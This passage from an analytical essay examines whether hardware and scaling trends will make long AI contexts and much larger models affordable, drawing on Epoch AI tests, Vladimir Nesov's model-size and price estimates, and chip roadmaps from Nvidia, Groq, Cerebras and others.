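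A difference in model design may be part of the reason. Epoch AI sent prompts of 50,000 to 900,000 tokens to models from both companies and measured the wait for the first token. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, the wait grew at an increasing rate as the prompt got longer, as it would if each token attended to all earlier ones. With Claude Sonnet 5, it grew almost linearly. The results for Claude Opus 5 were noisier but looked similar.

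Extrapolating the fitted curves to a prompt of 10 million tokens gives a wait of about 19 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and a little over two minutes for Claude Sonnet 5. Epoch AI calls this a stress test, since nobody has measured either model at that length. The experiment covers mostly prefill, so it doesn't test Pope's claim about memory reads during decode. But it does suggest that some designs could process far longer prompts without an enormous increase in arithmetic.

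### How much of the window models can use

A model may accept a million tokens and still use them poorly. Epoch AI's essay gives an early example from Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. In some runs, the model went off course and lost large sums well before the context window was full. Chatbot users see a milder form of this when a model keeps returning to its earlier mistakes in a long conversation, until they give up and start a new one. This is a problem for the idea of learning in context, which depends on models improving from their past mistakes.

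Epoch AI proposes more reinforcement learning as the remedy. Training on whole tasks rewards a model for staying consistent, and OpenAI had some success with this approach in its research assistant, Deep Research.

Models improved quickly on two tests that Epoch AI combined in its data on context windows. Fiction.liveBench tests understanding of long stories, and MRCR tests whether a model can retrieve one passage from a long conversation that contains similar passages. Epoch AI estimated the longest input at which each model would still score 80%. The estimate was about 6,900 tokens for a September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, 126,000 for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, and 877,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. Llama 4 Scout has a window of 10 million tokens, but its estimate was 464 tokens, less than a page of text.

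The estimates are very uncertain. Fiction.liveBench stops at 192,000 tokens, so the estimate of 877,000 is partly an extrapolation. Two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same version date, 25 March 2025, have estimates of 123,000 and 14,000 tokens. The difficulty of the test matters even more. Epoch AI used the version of MRCR with one distractor. With seven distractors, the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80% only on inputs of 8,000 tokens.

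Chroma, which builds a database for AI applications, makes a similar point about the "needle in a haystack" test, where a model must find one planted sentence in a long text. Models do well on it because they can match the words of the question to those of the sentence. When the two use different words, or when the model has to identify what is missing, accuracy drops as the input grows. Learning from months of work would be harder still, since the useful lesson might be spread over many sessions rather than stated in one sentence.

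Public evidence on the models of 2026 is thinner, and some of it is second-hand. The podcast My Weird Prompts, which has a machine-made transcript, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 32.2% on a newer version of MRCR, a test of long-context retrieval. It also reports that Subquadratic, a company that markets itself on long context, claims 83%. If the score for Claude Opus 4.7 is right, the model failed about two thirds of the time, although it accepts up to a million tokens.

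People who use a chatbot may not get the full context window its model offers. In June 2026, Android Authority reported that Google's Gemini app lost track of earlier material in conversations well before they reached the advertised million tokens. The site suspected that the app gives each chat a smaller window than the model has, and it asked Google to explain.

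## The case that larger connected systems will make larger models affordable

All the requests in a batch share the weights, so a model with ten times as many total parameters doesn't have to cost ten times as much per token, as long as the number of active parameters stays the same and its operator can serve large batches. But it needs ten times as much fast memory for its weights, plus memory for the caches. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and training on online forums, argued in 2025 that Nvidia's older systems had too little memory for the models that laboratories could by then afford to train.

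Those systems were servers of eight chips. Nesov calls their small size a "bug" that the 72-chip rack fixed. A larger scale-up system has more room for caches, so it can serve a larger batch, and each request takes up a smaller share of the system's time. Its chips can also split each matrix multiplication, a method called tensor parallelism, so each token arrives sooner. In practice, tensor parallelism works only over the fast links inside one scale-up system.

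A server with eight B200 chips has 1.53 TB of HBM, enough for Kimi K2.6's weights and the caches of about 290 sessions of 100,000 tokens each. A GB200 rack has nine times as many chips but can hold nearly 13 times as many sessions, about 3,700, because the weights take up a smaller share of its memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of a model with 10 trillion parameters take up 5 TB. They wouldn't fit on the server, but the rack would have more than 8 TB left for caches.

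Pipelining lets several racks serve a model too big for any one of them, because each rack stores only part of the weights, although, as Pope pointed out, it saves no memory for caches. This slows generation, since each token has to pass through the racks in turn. Around June 2026, Nesov used this trade-off between model size and speed to estimate the largest models that Nvidia's systems could serve at a reasonable speed in each year up to 2030.

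### How long a pipeline can be

Nesov starts with the time a chip needs to read one full stack of HBM. On a GB200 chip, a stack holds 24 GB and delivers 1 TB per second, so reading it takes 24 ms. A rack reads all its stacks in parallel, so reading the whole rack's HBM takes the same time. (The 23 ms given earlier comes from slightly different specifications.) The GB300 has 36 GB per stack at the same speed and takes 36 ms. On Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, a stack also holds 36 GB but delivers 2.75 TB per second, so reading it takes 13 ms. The older H100 takes 20 ms.

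He then sets a target of 80 tokens per second for each user. He assumes that speculative decoding, or multi-token prediction, in which the model itself proposes several tokens at once, triples the speed. Each pass through the model then yields three tokens and can take up to 37.5 ms (3/80 of a second). The target counts only the time spent reading memory, and he expects other delays to reduce the actual speed to about 60 tokens per second.

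Suppose that weights fill half of the memory and caches fill the other half, and that the pipeline has three GB200 racks. Three batches are in progress at any time, one on each rack. To process a batch, a rack reads all its weights but only that batch's caches, which are a third of the caches it stores. That is two thirds of its memory and takes 16 ms. All three racks together take 48 ms, which is too long. For a pipeline of N systems, the general rule is:

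> time for one pass = N × (read time ÷ 2) + (read time ÷ 2)

The first part is the time for the weights on all N systems. The second is the time for the caches, which stays the same however long the pipeline is, because each of the N systems reads one Nth of the caches it stores. Setting the total to 37.5 ms gives the longest possible pipeline:

> N = (75 ms ÷ read time) − 1, rounded down

For the GB200, 75 ÷ 24 − 1 is 2.1, so the pipeline can have two racks. For Rubin, 75 ÷ 13 − 1 is 4.8, so it can have four.

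Weights fill half the memory, and two 4-bit weights fit in a byte, so the largest model a pipeline can hold has as many parameters as the pipeline has bytes of HBM. Two GB200 racks with 13.8 TB each can hold 27.6 trillion parameters, which Nesov rounds down to 27 trillion. Four Rubin racks with 20.7 TB each can hold 83 trillion.

The table gives his results for all the systems. The years are when he expects operators to have enough of each system, about a year after its release. Rubin Ultra and Feynman are the generations after Rubin, and Kyber is a planned rack with 144 chips.

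| System | Year | HBM per system | Read time | Longest pipeline | Limit on total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-chip server | 2023 | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| H200, 8-chip server | 2024 | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200, 72-chip rack | 2025 | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27 trillion |
| GB300, 72-chip rack | 2026 | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion |
| Rubin, 72-chip rack | 2027 | 20 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |
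| Rubin Ultra, Kyber rack | 2028 | 110 TB | 12–13 ms | 4 | 442 trillion |
| Feynman (first year), 8 linked Kyber racks | 2029 | 590 TB | 16 ms | 3 | 1,700 trillion |
| Feynman (second year), 8 linked Kyber racks | 2030 | 740 TB | 14 ms | 4 | 2,900 trillion |

The GB300 has more memory than the GB200 but a lower limit, because its memory stacks hold more data but are no faster. Rubin has no more memory than the GB300, but its limit is four times as high because it reads that memory almost three times as fast.

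Rounding greatly affects some rows. With a target of 85 tokens per second instead of 80, the GB200 pipeline would shrink from two racks to one, and its limit would halve.

The assumption about bandwidth matters more. With Epoch AI's figure of 30% of peak bandwidth, two GB200 racks would deliver 25 tokens per second and four Rubin racks about 28, both below Epoch AI's minimum of 35. To reach 35, the operator would have to cut the pipelines to one GB200 rack or two Rubin racks, which would lower the limits on model size to about 14 trillion and 41 trillion parameters, respectively. The figures in the last column could therefore easily be too high by a factor of two.

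### What the training budget allows

A system that can hold a very large model is only useful if somebody can afford to train such a model. Nesov estimates how many operations a leading laboratory can use for pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He assumes pretraining takes three months and the chips run at 40% of their peak speed. For models released in 2026, he assumes a training system that draws 300 megawatts, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. For 2028, he assumes training uses 3 gigawatts of chips from the GB200's generation, out of the 10 gigawatts a company might have in total. This gives 2 × 10²⁸ operations.

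A laboratory can spend a given number of operations on a large model that reads little text or on a small one that reads a lot. Somewhere in between is the best result for the money. From Meta's report on Llama 3, Nesov takes about 40 training tokens per parameter as the best balance for a model that uses all its weights for every token. For mixture-of-experts models, he relies on a January 2025 paper. He reads it as putting the best balance at 120 tokens per active parameter when the model has 8 times as many total as active parameters, and at 240 when it has 30 times as many. (He calls this ratio "sparsity". It has nothing to do with sparse attention.)

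Nesov had earlier checked the figure of 120 against Llama 4 Behemoth, a model Meta announced in 2025. Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters and about 2 trillion in total, so the rule suggests 35 trillion training tokens. Meta said it had used more than 30 trillion. This gives the rule some support, but Behemoth took only about 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about 1/400 of the number Nesov assumes for 2028.

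Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. At 120 tokens per active parameter, the 2026 budget is enough to train a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters on 160 trillion tokens. If the ratio of total to active parameters is 8, the model has about 10 trillion parameters in total.

Training data runs short after 2026. Nesov assumes that there are 200 trillion tokens of usable data, perhaps half of them text. With a ratio of 30 total parameters to each active one, the best use of the 2028 budget would be a model with 3.7 trillion active parameters trained on 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times the assumed supply. He splits this factor of 4.5 evenly by taking its square root, about 2.1, so he makes the model 2.1 times larger and trains it on all the data 2.1 times. That gives 7.9 trillion active parameters and about 240 trillion in total.

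| Model year | Training operations | Active parameters | Total parameters | Passes over the data | Limit from serving hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 170 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.3 trillion |
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 530 billion | 4.2 trillion | 1 | 1.1–1.3 trillion |
| 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 900 billion | 7.2 trillion | 1 | 27 trillion |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 1 | 20–27 trillion |
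| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.3 | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 2.1 | 442 trillion |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 2.9 | 1,700 trillion |
| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 26 trillion | 790 trillion | 3.1 | 2,900 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 3.9 | 2,900 trillion |

The last row gives the 2030 hardware limit again, since Nesov makes no estimate for later chips.

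Only part of the jump from 10 trillion to 240 trillion parameters in two years comes from more computing. A 15-fold increase in operations would make the model about four times larger if nothing else changed. The rest of the increase comes from the higher ratio of total to active parameters and from the shortage of data.

Nesov's even split of the shortfall is one of his weaker assumptions. He bases it on a May 2026 paper that, in his words, can be taken to "vaguely suggest" it. There is better evidence that models can learn from repeated data. Nesov cites 2023 experiments in which training four times on a quarter of a dataset worked about as well as training once on all of it. His 2031 model makes 3.9 passes over its data, slightly fewer than the four in those experiments.

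### Why 2024 was the tightest year

In 2024, a laboratory could afford to train a model with 4.2 trillion parameters, but a pair of H100 servers or a single H200 server could only run a model less than a third that size at the target speed. The laboratory had to train a smaller model than its budget allowed or accept slow and expensive output.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, may have faced the same problem. Nesov guesses that it had around 7 trillion parameters and came out before there were enough GB200 racks to serve it. Five B200 servers could have held a model of that size, but each pass would have taken 68 ms, limiting output to 44 tokens per second even with a threefold speedup. He says that if GPT-4.5 ran faster than that, it was probably smaller.

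Demand, as well as memory, may have kept models small. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought far more demand than companies had expected. When a company spends much of its money on serving a model, it does better to train a smaller one on more text than the usual balance between model size and training text would suggest. Meta did this with Llama 3 70B, which has as many parameters as Llama 2 70B but took far more computing to train. A model of that size fits easily in one H100 server, so Nesov's limit can't explain why Meta didn't make it larger. Both memory and demand could have limited the size of the largest models.

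If memory was the main obstacle to larger models, models should grow quickly now that racks are replacing servers. If the main obstacle was the cost of serving them, companies would still want few active parameters, although they could add more total parameters at little extra cost per token.

By Nesov's estimates, hardware stops being the limit in 2028, even for models with a ratio of 30. In 2027, such a model would need 96 trillion parameters, more than the 83 trillion that four Rubin racks can hold. In 2028, four Kyber racks could hold 442 trillion, but the training budget supports only 240 trillion. Operators could then use fewer racks and deliver tokens faster. Even at 30% of peak bandwidth, two Kyber racks could serve the 240-trillion-parameter model at about 45 tokens per second.

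The change in 2028 is less sharp than it sounds. The same formulas give about 19 trillion parameters for a 2025 model with a ratio of 30, which would already fit in two GB200 racks. A 2026 model would have about 30 trillion, slightly too many to fit.

Nesov's figures for 2028 also depend on Kyber racks with 110 TB of memory arriving on time. SemiAnalysis has since reported that Kyber has slipped to 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*) and that Nvidia has cancelled the larger version of Rubin Ultra (Long Yue, *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*). Nvidia denies the delay (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). If the smaller Rubin Ultra has half the memory, four racks could hold about 221 trillion parameters, just short of the 240 trillion.

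### A price for the 2028 model

A model 24 times larger need not cost 24 times as much, because the cost of input depends on arithmetic, which grows only with the active parameters. Nesov uses this to estimate a price for the 2028 model, starting from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which costs $10 per million input tokens. He assumes that Mythos 5 is the 2026 model in his table, with 1.3 trillion active parameters.

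The 2028 model has six times as many active parameters, so each input token takes six times as much arithmetic. Each Rubin processor die does 17.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, 3.5 times as many as a GB200 die. But an hour's use of a die costs about 90% more, because the rack draws 225 kilowatts instead of 140 and Nesov expects each gigawatt of data centre to cost 20% more per year. Rubin therefore does about 1.8 times as many operations per dollar. Six divided by 1.8 is about 3.3, so the input price rises from $10 to $33 per million tokens. He sets the output price at five times that, or $165.

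The cost of output depends largely on the cache. Nesov expects the cache per token to grow with the square root of the active parameters, or more slowly. With six times as many active parameters, the cache per token would be about 2.5 times as large. At the same context length, output would then become cheaper relative to input.

He expects companies to use up this advantage by allowing longer contexts, until output again costs five or six times as much as input. Pope's equation for the crossover between arithmetic and memory time gives a similar result. With six times the active parameters and 2.5 times the cache, the crossover comes at a context about 2.5 times longer. Rubin also does more arithmetic for each byte it reads, which reduces that increase to about twofold. Larger models would make long contexts cheaper relative to short ones, even though every token would cost more.

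Input cost closely follows active parameters only when attention accounts for a small share of the computation. Epoch AI's timing tests of GPT-5.6 suggest that this share isn't always small, though Epoch AI considers the extra cost tolerable up to about a million tokens. Nesov's rule should also work better for larger models, because computation on the weights grows faster with model size than computation on attention.

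The starting price is a bigger problem. At 65% of peak speed, a GB200 rack could process about 180,000 input tokens per second for a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters, ignoring attention. At the earlier rent of $288 an hour, that comes to 44 cents per million tokens, less than a twentieth of Nesov's starting price of $10. Idle time, attention and 8-bit arithmetic would raise the cost, but probably not that far. Nesov thinks the gross margin may be above 70% and the price could fall a good deal. His $33 is therefore a forecast of what Anthropic or a competitor might charge if margins stay the same, although the hardware would allow a much lower price.

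### Can a model spread over many small systems?

DeepSeek found a way to spread the experts in a layer across more than one scale-up system, although Nesov assumes they have to stay inside one. In an earlier discussion of the same argument, a reader pointed out that the smallest group of machines DeepSeek uses to generate output with DeepSeek-V3 has 40 servers and 320 chips. The group has about 25 TB of memory, almost twice as much as a GB200 rack.

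Nesov accepts that this works for DeepSeek-V3 but doubts that it will work for the largest models. The chips have to exchange data twice in every layer, so any delay on the slower network is repeated many times. He also thinks that once a model has 30 times as many total as active parameters, adding more total parameters improves it too little to justify making every token slower or more expensive.

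Zhao and colleagues calculate that the slower network would limit DeepSeek-V3 to 67 tokens per second. That means about 15 ms of communication per pass, or 40% of the 37.5 ms that Nesov allows, which is a serious delay but not a prohibitive one. A model hundreds of times larger would send more data per token, probably through more layers, so Nesov's doubts seem reasonable for the models he predicts for 2028 and later. For a model of a few trillion parameters, his limits for the older servers are probably too strict. DeepSeek's method would have let laboratories serve larger models in 2024 than the table suggests, though more slowly.

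### How much the scaling assumptions matter

Another reader questioned the number of training tokens per parameter. Nesov's approach resembles the Chinchilla scaling law, which recommends about 20 tokens per parameter and comes from much smaller experiments. The reader preferred a newer law, Farseer, under which the best number of tokens per parameter rises with the size of the training run. Nesov answered that Farseer's experiments stop at 3 × 10²¹ operations, millions of times below the budgets in question. He expects the best ratio to stay fairly stable and prefers to take it directly from experiments. The reader replied that the Chinchilla formula's errors on Farseer's data follow a clear pattern, which suggests that the formula is missing something.

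Neither side can settle this with public data, but the answer makes little difference to the size of the models. Once data is scarce, Nesov's way of dividing the shortfall makes the number of active parameters inversely proportional to the fourth root of the tokens per parameter. If the best balance were 480 tokens per parameter instead of 240, his 2028 model would be 16% smaller. The amount of data matters more. The same reader suggested that laboratories may have far more than 200 trillion tokens, including images, video and code from their users. With 400 trillion, the model would be 29% smaller.

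The ratio of total to active parameters matters most. With a ratio of 8 instead of 30, the 2028 model would have about 9.4 trillion active parameters but only 75 trillion in total. Nesov bases the ratio of 30 on the January 2025 paper. He interprets it as showing that, compared with a model that uses all its weights for every token, a ratio of 8 improves a model as much as tripling its training compute, and a ratio of 30 as much as a sixfold increase. But a higher ratio also requires more training data, and he concedes that it helps less when data is scarce. He assumes a ratio of 30 for the models with the largest shortage of data.

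Kimi K2.6 already has a ratio of 31, but Nesov doesn't think this suggests that the largest models will have ratios that high. He argues that Chinese laboratories design their models for servers that hold about a trillion parameters, and lack the computing power to train or serve models with more active parameters. If the total is fixed, a model with more active parameters gives better answers. A high ratio is the best choice only when the number of active parameters is fixed and there is memory to spare.

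### Guesses about unpublished models

Leading American laboratories seldom publish the sizes of their models, so Nesov relies on rumours and inference. His training budget for 2023 comes from rumours that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 20,000 to 25,000 chips. The main check on his table for that year is another rumour, that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, which is somewhat more than his limit of 1.3 trillion. He explains the gap by noting that slow output was less of a problem then, because long reasoning wasn't yet a concern. The sizes he gives for GPT-4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 are guesses.

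His estimates have also changed. In 2025, Nesov wrote that 72-chip racks were large enough for the models that laboratories could train, and that hardware shouldn't become the limit again. Around the end of that year, he thought models with tens of trillions of parameters might arrive by late 2026. They would run on Google's Ironwood chips, whose large groups have at least about 50 TB of memory, and Nvidia's racks would lag behind. By mid-2026, he had lowered his estimate for that year's largest models to 10 trillion parameters, which fits comfortably in a single Nvidia rack.

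By contrast, *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026), from the consultancy Omdia, reports that the parameter counts of the largest models have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, which is less than 30% over five years. In the two years before that, they grew more than 100-fold. Omdia's figure is hard to interpret because so many model sizes are secret, and a trend from years of small servers is little evidence of what companies will do with much larger systems. But it does show that a large increase would break with the recent past.

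Nesov replies to such doubts that his figures are closer to a minimum than to a precise forecast. Most of the cost of a token comes from the active parameters and the cache, so companies have little reason to keep total parameters far below what their installed hardware allows. This is a good argument that models will grow beyond their 2024 sizes, since extra experts add little to the cost of serving a large batch. It is a weaker argument for 240 trillion parameters in 2028, which would also require a training budget 15 times larger, a much higher ratio of total to active parameters than he assumes for today's largest models, and racks that Nvidia has yet to deliver.

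## What chip roadmaps promise, and what has slipped

Between Nvidia's H100 (2022) and its Vera Rubin chips (2026), memory bandwidth per chip grew 6.6-fold and memory capacity 3.6-fold. But each generation also costs more to buy and to power, so bandwidth per dollar has improved slowly and capacity per dollar may have fallen. If chips still cost the same, long contexts would now be far cheaper.

The table compares nine chips from four companies. Arithmetic speed is for 4-bit numbers unless marked otherwise.

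| Chip | Peak speed (quadrillion operations per second) | HBM per chip | Bandwidth per chip | Chips per scale-up system | HBM per system | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2 (8-bit) | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 8 | 0.64 TB | Shipped from 2022 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 10 | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | 72 | 13.4 TB | Shipping |
| Nvidia GB300 | 15 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 72 | 20.7 TB | Shipping |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | 35 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 72 | 20.7 TB | Shipping since 2026 |
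| Nvidia Rubin Ultra (two dies) | about 35 | about 380 GB | about 31 TB/s | 72, later 144 | about 27 TB, later 55 TB | Announced for 2027 |
| Nvidia Feynman | not published | about 510 GB | about 32 TB/s | up to 1,152 | about 590 TB | Announced for 2028 |
| Google TPU 8i | 10 | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | 1,152 | 332 TB | Announced for late 2026 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2.5 (8-bit) | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s | 144 | 20.7 TB | Shipping since December 2025 |
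| AMD MI455X | 40 | 432 GB | 19.6 TB/s | 72 | 31 TB | Announced for late 2026 |

Most figures in the table are the makers' own specifications. The memory figures for Rubin Ultra and Feynman are estimates based on the totals Nesov assumes for whole systems. Nvidia also advertises 50 quadrillion operations per second for Vera Rubin in inference, but that number depends on a compression feature, so the table uses the rate without it.

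### Growth per generation

| Step | 8-bit arithmetic | 4-bit arithmetic | HBM capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to GB200 | 2.5× | new | 2.3× | 2.4× |
| GB200 to GB300 | 1× | 1.5× | 1.5× | 1× |
| GB300 to Vera Rubin | 3.5× | 2.3× | 1× | 2.75× |
| Vera Rubin to Rubin Ultra (two dies) | about 1× | about 1× | about 1.3× | about 1.4× |

Neither of the two generations after the GB200 improved both memory capacity and bandwidth. Over the four years from the H100 to Vera Rubin, bandwidth grew on average about 1.6-fold a year, capacity 1.4-fold and 8-bit arithmetic speed 1.7-fold.

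These figures support Pope's claim that new hardware doesn't make long contexts cheaper relative to short ones. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. The GB200 and GB300 can do 625, and Vera Rubin nearly 800. Arithmetic speed has grown slightly faster than memory bandwidth, so the crossover, the context length at which reading the cache starts to take longer than the arithmetic, is now somewhat shorter. For Kimi K2.6, whose weights use 4-bit numbers, it is about a fifth shorter on Vera Rubin than on the GB200.

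### Growth per dollar

Nesov estimates that an hour on a Rubin chip costs about 1.9 times as much as an hour on a GB200, so he calculates that a dollar buys 1.8 times as much arithmetic on Rubin. At that price, a dollar also rents 1.4 times as much bandwidth but about a fifth less HBM.

In the earlier example of Kimi K2.6 with a million tokens of context, a million output tokens cost $16.90 on a GB200 rack at 30% of peak bandwidth. On a Vera Rubin rack, at the higher rent, they would cost about $12. The cost of processing the million-token input would fall from 35 cents to about 19 cents, because it depends on arithmetic speed.

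At that rate, a hundredfold fall in the cost of reading a cache would take 13 such steps, or around two decades. That is slightly more than the earlier estimate of 7 to 12 generations, which assumed that the rent per chip wouldn't rise. The new figure is based on one pair of chips and one person's estimate of the rent, and a price war among chipmakers could make the cost fall considerably faster. Still, on these figures, hardware alone seems unlikely to bring a context of 100 million tokens within a few years.

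### What HBM adds to the bill

HBM for 2026 sold out before the year began. SK Hynix, the largest producer, told investors in October 2025 that it had customers for all its 2026 output, and Micron said in December that it had settled prices and volumes for all its 2026 HBM. South Korean newspapers reported that Nvidia would pay SK Hynix about $560 for a 36 GB stack of HBM4, the type used in Vera Rubin. A stack of the previous type cost about $370.

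The new stack costs 50% more than the old one for the same capacity, but it has 2.75 times the bandwidth, so each unit of bandwidth costs 45% less.

A Vera Rubin chip has eight stacks of HBM and a rack has 576, which makes the rack's HBM worth about $323,000. Over four years of continuous use, that comes to 13 cents per chip-hour. If Nvidia marks the memory up to earn its usual gross margin of about 75%, the rack's owner pays 51 cents per chip-hour for it.

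SemiAnalysis estimates that GB200 costs $1.86 per chip-hour for a large company that owns its racks. At Nesov's ratio, Vera Rubin would cost about $3.60. If the price of HBM doubled from its late-2025 level, the owner's costs would rise by about 4% without the markup and 14% with it. A doubling is quite possible, given how short memory has been. Scarce HBM probably affects long contexts more by limiting the number of racks Nvidia can build than by raising the price of each one.

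### A chip for reading long prompts

Prefill hardly needs fast memory, so a chip with expensive HBM leaves most of its bandwidth unused during prefill. Nvidia designed a cheaper chip for this work, Rubin CPX, which it announced in September 2025 for prompts of a million tokens or more. The chip was meant to do up to 30 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, not far below Vera Rubin, but with GDDR7, the memory used in graphics cards. GDDR7 has much less bandwidth than HBM and draws much less power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026). At $560 per HBM stack, leaving out the HBM would save about $4,500 per chip, minus the price of the GDDR7.

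Six months later, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, didn't mention CPX in his keynote at the company's GTC conference, and his slides showed a different product, Groq 3 LPX, instead. ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA* reports that when journalists asked about CPX, company representatives said Nvidia was concentrating on adding the Groq chips to speed up decode. Nvidia hasn't formally cancelled CPX, and Tom's Hardware thinks some customers may still install it because they have already adapted their software.

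LPX replaced CPX on the roadmap, but the two products do different jobs. ServeTheHome mistakenly describes CPX as a decode chip, which one of its readers corrects. The same reader suspects that Nvidia had trouble securing enough GDDR7, and that new demand of unknown size would have unsettled both the memory makers and Nvidia's own graphics-card business. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this.

Without CPX, prefill stays on the standard Rubin chips. This most affects users who submit a long document once and want a short answer, because arithmetic accounts for most of the cost of those requests. It has little effect on agents that keep their cache and write a lot of output.

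### A chip for writing quickly

Groq was a start-up that made inference chips that keep their data in SRAM instead of HBM. SRAM takes up so much space on the processor that each chip can hold only a little of it. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a licence to Groq's technology and hired many of its key staff, according to *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site iFeng.

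Nvidia's product page lists 500 MB of SRAM per chip, with 150 TB/s of bandwidth. The 256 chips in an LPX rack together have 128 GB of SRAM and about 40,000 TB/s of bandwidth.

| | Vera Rubin rack | Groq 3 LPX rack |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 256 |
| Fast memory | 20,700 GB of HBM | 128 GB of SRAM |
| Bandwidth | 1,584 TB/s | about 40,000 TB/s |
| Time to read all the fast memory | 13 ms | about 0.003 ms |
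| Kimi K2.6 caches of a million tokens that would fit, without the weights | 590 | 3 |

The LPX rack has 25 times the bandwidth of the Vera Rubin rack but less than 1% of its memory, so it can't hold a large model alone. The current Groq chip works with numbers of 8 bits or more, so Kimi K2.6's trillion parameters would take up 1,000 GB, or eight LPX racks. Nvidia plans a version for 2027, LP35, that handles 4-bit numbers, which would halve the memory needed. ServeTheHome reports that LP40, planned for 2028, will use Nvidia's own fast links.

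### Where the long cache sits

Operators can use LPX racks alongside Vera Rubin racks in three ways, according to Nvidia's technical blog. The Rubin chips can do the prefill and leave the whole decode stage to the Groq chips in the LPX racks. The two types of chip can share the work within each layer of the model. Or the Groq chips can run a small draft model for speculative decoding, while the Rubin chips check its output.

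If LPX handles the whole decode stage, both the weights and the cache have to fit in its SRAM, which is realistic for small models. In a test that Nvidia cites, LPX generated more than 3,400 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context, but the model had only 31 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Kimi K2.6.

For large models, Nvidia proposes to split each layer between Groq and Rubin chips. The Groq chips hold the experts and do the computation that is done on each token separately. The Rubin chips do the prefill and the attention, according to a passage from Nvidia's announcement on the forum SemiWiki. Data has to travel between the two racks in every layer, for every output token. The cache for a long context stays in the Rubin chips' HBM.

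This arrangement speeds up reading the weights but not reading the cache, so it helps less as contexts get longer. Suppose a Vera Rubin rack serves 100 sessions with Kimi K2.6. With 8,000 tokens of context each, every pass reads 500 GB of weights and 28 GB of caches, and moving the experts to SRAM removes nearly all of that traffic. With a million tokens each, the caches come to 3,500 GB, and the move removes at most an eighth of the traffic. In a full rack of million-token sessions, the weights are only about 2% of what the chips read, so the operator would be renting extra racks for almost no gain in speed.

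Nvidia advertises LPX for "million-token context" and promises up to 35 times more throughput per megawatt for trillion-parameter models, but the projection behind these claims uses contexts of 32,000 to 400,000 tokens. A large gain is plausible when an operator wants very fast output and keeps batches small, because the weights then make up most of the traffic, but it would not necessarily make long contexts cheap.

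Drafting is more promising for long contexts, since each accepted guess saves a read of the cache. A Groq rack could run a larger, more accurate draft model than the Rubin chips could in the same time, so the main model might accept more guesses per pass. The saving would depend on how well the draft model predicts text when it can't keep the whole context in SRAM.

### The Cerebras alternative

Cerebras, which also makes chips with on-chip memory, splits the work between machines differently. Its CS-3 system has one wafer-sized processor with 44 GB of SRAM. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia and Cerebras announced a joint design in which GB300 racks do the prefill and CS-3 systems do the decode.

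Here, software called KVPortal sends the cache from the GPU to the Cerebras machines over Ethernet, as GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) explains. Kimi K2.6's cache for a million tokens is 35 GB, so sending it would take 0.7 seconds over a single 400-gigabit link and much less over several at once, a modest delay after a prefill that takes seconds. Storing the cache is harder, because Kimi K2.6's weights would fill 12 CS-3 systems even at 4 bits per weight, and every million-token session would take up four fifths of another system.

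Cerebras has reported five times the throughput per megawatt from this kind of split. But according to GeekRadar, that test paired Cerebras machines with AMD chips, used a 120-billion-parameter model, and compared the result with Cerebras machines working alone. In the December announcement, neither company gave a comparable figure for the pairing with Nvidia.

AMD also has an arrangement with Cerebras. *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode* (Amir, 2026) contrasts this with Nvidia's decision to pay for Groq's technology. All three companies are therefore using on-chip memory for decode, mainly to increase speed. OpenAI promises 750 tokens per second from its "Ultrafast" mode, which runs on Cerebras hardware.

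### Nvidia's reasons

Nvidia promotes LPX as a way to reduce waiting time and increase revenue. Agents produce long chains of output, and Nvidia says this creates a new performance problem: decode latency, the delay in producing that output. Dion Harris, a senior director at the company, said in August 2026 that cloud providers could charge more for fast tokens and sell premium plans to customers who can't wait. He also said LPX wasn't meant to replace GPUs, and that each part of the work should run on a processor with the right price and capability, iFeng reports.

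In Nvidia's own projection, the two fastest tiers are priced at $45 and $150 and use a model with 2 trillion parameters and 400,000 tokens of context. The tier for the same model with 128,000 tokens of context costs $6. Nvidia expects LPX to bring in ten times as much revenue per watt, which requires many customers to pay the top prices.

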